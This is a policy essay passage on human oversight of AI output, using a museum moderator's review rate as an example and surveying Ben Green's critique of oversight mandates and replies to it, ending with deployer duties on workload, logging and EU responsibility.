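Suppose a moderator reviews 12 ships a minute for six hours, or 4,320 in a day. If 1% are misfires and the moderator catches 90% of them, about four reach the wall every day. The museum chose the pace, the filter and the number of staff, so it is responsible for those four. Disciplining the moderator for each one would only teach them to block anything doubtful and to hide mistakes.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments. The evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies expected. Green argues that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility. He proposes that an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit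 both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

Several scholars accept much of the evidence but see more use for a human overseer. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often add a human without deciding what the human is for. A person can correct errors, slow a process down or give those affected someone to deal with, and each job needs different working conditions. Johann Laux (2023) assumes that overseers will sometimes fail and proposes designing oversight so that others check them. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue that oversight can be effective if the person has the power to intervene, access to relevant information, enough self-control and suitable intentions.

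Green was writing about government decisions, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, where the right answer may stay unknown for years. A moderator looking for obscene pictures has a clearer task, and an operator can measure how well they do it within weeks by planting misfires. Green's criticism applies more strongly to checking facts. If a museum makes one tired person responsible for 700 captions an hour and advertises "human oversight", it reassures visitors and gives the museum someone to blame, but does very little to make the captions accurate.

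The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues imply practical duties for a deployer. The moderator must be free to stop the system and able to see the visitor's input, consult a reference source and call a colleague. They also need regular breaks and a queue they can keep up with, so that they stay attentive. The museum must not tie their pay to how quickly they approve output, because that would give them a reason to overlook problems.

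Records protect the moderator as well as the museum. Besides the decisions and their times, the log should record how many outputs were waiting, how long the moderator had been on shift and whether they had asked for help. The moderator should be able to see the log after an incident, because otherwise only the employer can use it to explain what happened.

According to the European Commission, employees who act under an organisation's instructions are not separate deployers under EU law. The organisation remains the deployer, even if it hires contractors to run the system. The public notice of editorial responsibility can name an organisation or a job title instead of an individual. The museum should name itself in that notice, and its public apology should not name whoever was at the desk that afternoon.
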